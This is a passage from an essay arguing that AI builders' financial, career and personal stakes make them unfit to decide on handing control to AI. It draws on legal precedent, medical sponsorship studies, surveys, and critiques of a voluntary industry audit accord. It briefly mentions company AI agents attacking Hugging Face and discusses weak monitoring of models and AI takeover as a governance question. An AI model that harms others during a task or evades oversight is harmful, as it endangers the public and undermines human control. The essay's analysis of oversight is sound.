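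A conflict of interest can also bar someone from deciding, even if her judgement is sound. In law, nobody may judge their own cause. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling for a canal company because he owned shares in it. They did so even though Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him "in the remotest degree". The Lords then considered the case themselves and also found for the company.

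The rule covers people who decide what happens to others, as an AI builder would if he decided humanity's succession. It would apply to him even if he proved that he was sincere. The rule doesn't stop people from pursuing their own interests in their own affairs, so a café owner may choose her opening hours purely to make money.

### What the builders stand to gain

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). An employee's 100,000 shares would have been worth $2.85 million more at the opening price than at the offer price.

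A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the warning doesn't show bad faith. But it helps only people who are deciding whether to buy shares. An investor who thinks the risk is too high can protect her savings by investing elsewhere, but she would still be exposed to the catastrophe itself.

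The people with the most to gain also keep most of the control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to protect its public mission. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This lets the directors give up some profit for safety, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the company for getting the balance wrong.

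A researcher also has a career to protect, because if he concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, he should find another job. Jacob Coxon did this in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Stoller (2026) reports in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger then said most of the company's employees agreed with Coxon about the danger, so many worried people stay. Still, when people leave for Coxon's reasons, a survey of AI builders a year later will find them slightly more comfortable with their work, because it will no longer include those who left.

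Rivalry is harder to separate from principle. Dario Amodei told a critic in October that the pressures Anthropic's good example puts on rivals to be safer are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei may well be right, since few companies copy a failing business. But somebody who simply wanted to win would find this belief convenient, because it makes every commercial success a contribution to safety. A stock market listing adds commercial pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may think Anthropic slow and "too safe", even if it was right to wait.

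Some builders also hope that AI will make them famous or keep them alive. Suppose that AI would cure ageing for everyone living when it arrived, that a system built today would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, and that ten more years of work would reduce this chance to 1 per cent. A builder with an even chance of living another ten years would have a 90 per cent chance of survival if the system were built now, and about 50 per cent if it were delayed. A child almost certain to live that long would have a 90 per cent chance if it were built now, and about 98 per cent if it were delayed. The builder might sincerely believe that humanity shouldn't wait, without noticing how much his own age influences this belief.

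These interests don't determine everything builders do. In the same reply, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees that the costs were real. Stoller, however, thinks executives have whipped up a panic about extinction while asking to write the rules for their own industry. They may have done, but this kind of explanation should be treated with care, because if reassuring the public and frightening it both count as salesmanship, nothing a builder could say would be evidence against it.

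### Why replacement might come to seem good

Money and rivalry explain why someone would want to build AI, but not why he would welcome being replaced by it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that what they are building could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good people. This conflict is uncomfortable, so ideas that relieve the discomfort will spread, whether or not they are true.

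A builder can relieve this discomfort by deciding that the risk is small, or that it's better for responsible people to build the technology first. Kulveit thinks these are the more common solutions. But the builder can also decide that replacement would be good, because AI systems are our children and ought to inherit the world, or because they are the next stage of evolution and nobody can stop them anyway. He can then see himself as a hero instead of someone who is endangering others. Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people who are socially close to the development of AI that matches human abilities, and to grow as such AI gets closer.

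One of Kulveit's readers objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. This criticism is fair. For instance, someone who dreads becoming obsolete has a motive to believe that machines can't be conscious. Kulveit says he isn't discussing whether successionist ideas are true, though he thinks they are false.

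Kulveit's hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by comparing AI builders with people who know the same arguments about risk but do other work, such as academics who study AI policy. If he is right, the builders should be more favourable to replacement, and those who joined a company before forming a view should become more favourable the longer they stay. Such results would be a reason to discount the builders' enthusiasm, but not a reason to think that succession would be bad.

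### What medicine has learned about interests

Researchers have studied conflicts of interest far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with those funded by others. Its main measure was the risk ratio, the proportion of industry-funded studies with a given feature divided by the proportion of other studies with it.

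| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If half of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about two-thirds of industry studies did. The last interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship affected results on harms.

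Companies may pay to test their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the difference in results, but it doesn't easily explain why industry studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. The industry studies scored about as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and better on keeping doctors and patients from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can run a careful trial and still get the answer it wants by comparing its drug with a weak rival, or by measuring whatever the drug does best. An AI company that designs its own safety tests has the same opportunities, and a reader who checked only whether it had run the tests carefully wouldn't notice if it had designed them to get the answer it wanted.

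Making people declare their interests is the obvious remedy, but it can make their advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. On average, advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if this incentive was not disclosed, and $24.16 if they knew the guessers had been told about it. The guessers who were told allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who were not told.

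Cain and colleagues thought that advisers might exaggerate because they expected people to discount their advice, and might also feel freer to mislead people who had been warned. The experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, although guessing at coins for a few dollars is very different from advising governments about superintelligence, and a builder has a reputation to protect. Disclosure is a popular idea. Parekh supports a proposal by the investor Bill Gurley that founders and regulators should declare where they stand on handing control to AI. The public should certainly know, but declaring that he favours handover doesn't change a founder's view, and he may feel that he has done his duty by declaring it.

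Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict avoided it more often if they would have to disclose it. An AI company could apply this finding by letting its safety staff take their pay in something other than company shares.

### An unusual group of people

Even builders with nothing to gain would not be much like the people they were deciding for. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Companies made more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, according to the following year's Index, cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The think tank Interface estimated in 2024 that women made up 22 per cent of AI professionals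 worldwide and less than 14 per cent of senior executives. The field is more varied in where leading researchers studied. Among those working at American institutions in 2022, about as many had taken their first degree in China as in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo.

AI experts also think differently from other people. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts who had spoken or published at AI conferences.

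| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Have little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is, but they trust the companies that make it only slightly more than the public does. Their employers seem to affect this trust. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

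Male experts were also more optimistic than female experts, with 63 per cent of the men expecting AI to be good for the country, against 36 per cent of the women. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. If half had been women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56. So hiring many more women might shift expert opinion, but it would close only about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

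Estlund raised a similar difficulty about giving extra votes to educated people. A defender of the scheme could correct for known differences in race, sex and class by adjusting the votes to match the population. Estlund thought people could still reasonably suspect that the educated shared some other bias that nobody had identified and so could not be corrected. Under his acceptability requirement, a reasonable suspicion can defeat a claim to power even without proof.

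One easily identified source of bias among AI builders is that they all chose to build AI. Adjusting for sex or nationality can't correct this, because a company that recruited equally from every country would still be staffed by people who thought the work was worth doing. The whole electorate may have hidden biases too, as Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out, but people from many walks of life are often biased in different directions, whereas builders have all been selected in the same way.

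The remaining gap doesn't prove that the experts are biased. They may be more hopeful because they know more. Or they may correctly expect AI to benefit them personally, as AI researchers have excellent reasons to do, but be wrong that it will benefit everyone else. The surveys don't show which explanation is correct, and a member of the public wondering whether to defer to the experts can't tell either.

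American opinion of AI had not improved much by late 2026. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, had asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of those, 64 per cent said that nobody should build it until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as fast as they could. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so its poll deserves the same caution as a company's.

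These polls are related to handover, but they didn't cover it directly. Someone might want slower progress and still be glad to have a trustworthy AI in charge at the end. People who insisted on controllable AI would presumably object to giving it lasting control, but the pollsters didn't ask them. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of humanity, and Parekh notes that AI is more popular in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Builders might therefore get more support in a worldwide vote than in an American one, but they would need to hold such a vote, or something like it, before they could claim that support.

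### Audits for the companies' own boards

The American government has mostly asked builders to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, and an internal team makes sure the controls operate as intended. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

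Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord is better than nothing. An engineer who knows that an outsider will read her test results has a reason to be more careful, and a company that ignores a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. Companies can also change their own rules faster than Congress can pass a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord in many ways as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

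But the accord barely reduces the conflict of interest. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority gets a copy, and reports that Mark Zuckerberg described the committee as each company's own board of directors. Calling the committee independent doesn't help much. Independent directors are usually independent of the managers, but they are still supposed to care about the company's success and often own its shares, as the Lord Chancellor owned shares in the canal company.

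A defender could reply that financial audits work in a similar way. An American public company's board committee hires the accountants who check its books, and investors rely on the result. But the law says when an accountant is too close to a company to audit it, a public body inspects the auditors' work, and the company has to publish its accounts. The accord has nothing equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then pronounce them excellent. (Desai's own firm sells assessments of AI, so she has an interest in stricter rules. But anyone can read the two-page accord and see that she is right about what it leaves out.)

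Nobody has explained what would happen to a company that broke its safety commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding but announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said it was very hard for somebody from outside to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a good reason to pay outsiders well and give them plenty of time, but a poor reason to let insiders assess their own work. An internal team can't do much good if the people above it are in a hurry. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

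Better rules could fix most of these faults. For example, a public body could choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies, and publish the auditors' findings. The public would have much better evidence about how dangerous the systems were. But an auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work. Even a perfect audit wouldn't show that the company was entitled to decide how much of the remaining danger other people had to accept.

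### If everyone has a stake

A builder may object that this standard would disqualify everyone. Ordinary savers will own Anthropic shares through index funds and retirement plans, as Revell (2026) explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. A translator who opposes AI may be worried about her job, and an AI safety charity would lose its donors if people stopped being afraid of AI. If everyone has an interest, it seems unfair to hold the builders' interests against them.

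He is right that his critics have interests, and people should discount their testimony too. But some people have much more at stake than others. A saver with $50,000 in a fund that puts 2 per cent of its money into Anthropic owns $1,000 of the company. If Anthropic gave up advanced AI and went bankrupt, she would lose that $1,000, while a founder would lose a fortune and his life's work.

James Madison faced a more general version of this problem in the tenth of the *Federalist Papers* (1787). He accepted that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", but observed that lawmakers constantly do something similar, as when creditors and debtors in a legislature vote on a law about debts. His solution was a large republic with so many different interests that no single one could easily dominate. If everyone has a stake in succession, that is a good reason to include everyone in the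 decision rather than leave it to a few people whose stakes are all on the same side.

### Is humanity judging its own cause?

Someone who favours succession can also apply to humans the rule that no one should judge their own cause. Humans would lose their place if AI took over, so they are hardly impartial about whether it should. Slaveholders were sure slavery was right, and a vote confined to them would have kept it. A vote confined to humans on whether humans should stay in charge looks uncomfortably similar.

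This objection is partly correct. Humans have a stake in whether a future run by AI would be more valuable than one run by people, so their opinions on that question may be biased. People who find it obvious that humans matter most should wonder how much of that belief comes from being human. But builders who favour succession may still be serving their companies' interests, even if they could claim to deserve more trust because they are arguing against their own species.

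Bernard Williams thought humans needn't be embarrassed about taking their own side. In *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Some humans might be persuaded to help them, and Williams thought the only question left to ask those people would be "Which side are you on?" That question will appeal to anyone who already feels loyal to humanity, but it won't convince a critic who replies that a slaveholder could have asked the same thing about his own race.

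A better answer doesn't rely on loyalty. An impartial judge settles a dispute between other people, whereas a person who has to consent has something of her own at stake. When a hospital asks a woman to give a kidney to a stranger, nobody has a stronger interest in the answer than she does. She may be selfish, and biased about how much the operation would hurt, but it would be absurd to disqualify her on those grounds and let an impartial panel decide for her. Her refusal counts because it is her kidney, whether or not she is a good judge of where it would do the most good.

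This also explains what was wrong with the slaveholders' vote. They were disposing of other people's freedom, and nobody asked the slaves, whose consent was what mattered. In a handover, humanity would be giving away its own power to govern itself, so it is in the position of the woman in the hospital. It would be in the slaveholders' position if it used a vote to justify enslaving conscious AIs. Humans would then be judging their own case, and the AIs, or somebody who could speak for them, would have a right to be heard. But the AIs' right not to be enslaved would not give them a right to rule humans.

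The objector might still ask for an impartial judge to decide whether humans' refusal is reasonable, but it is hard to see who that could be. An AI that would take over has at least as much at stake as the humans it would replace, and whoever trained it may have shaped its opinion. Builders have all the interests described above. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to hear a case about federal judges' pay because every possible replacement had the same interest, and it thought a biased judge was better than none. Humanity has a stronger claim to judge its own case than those judges did, because they were deciding what the government owed them, while people who refuse a handover are only keeping what they have.
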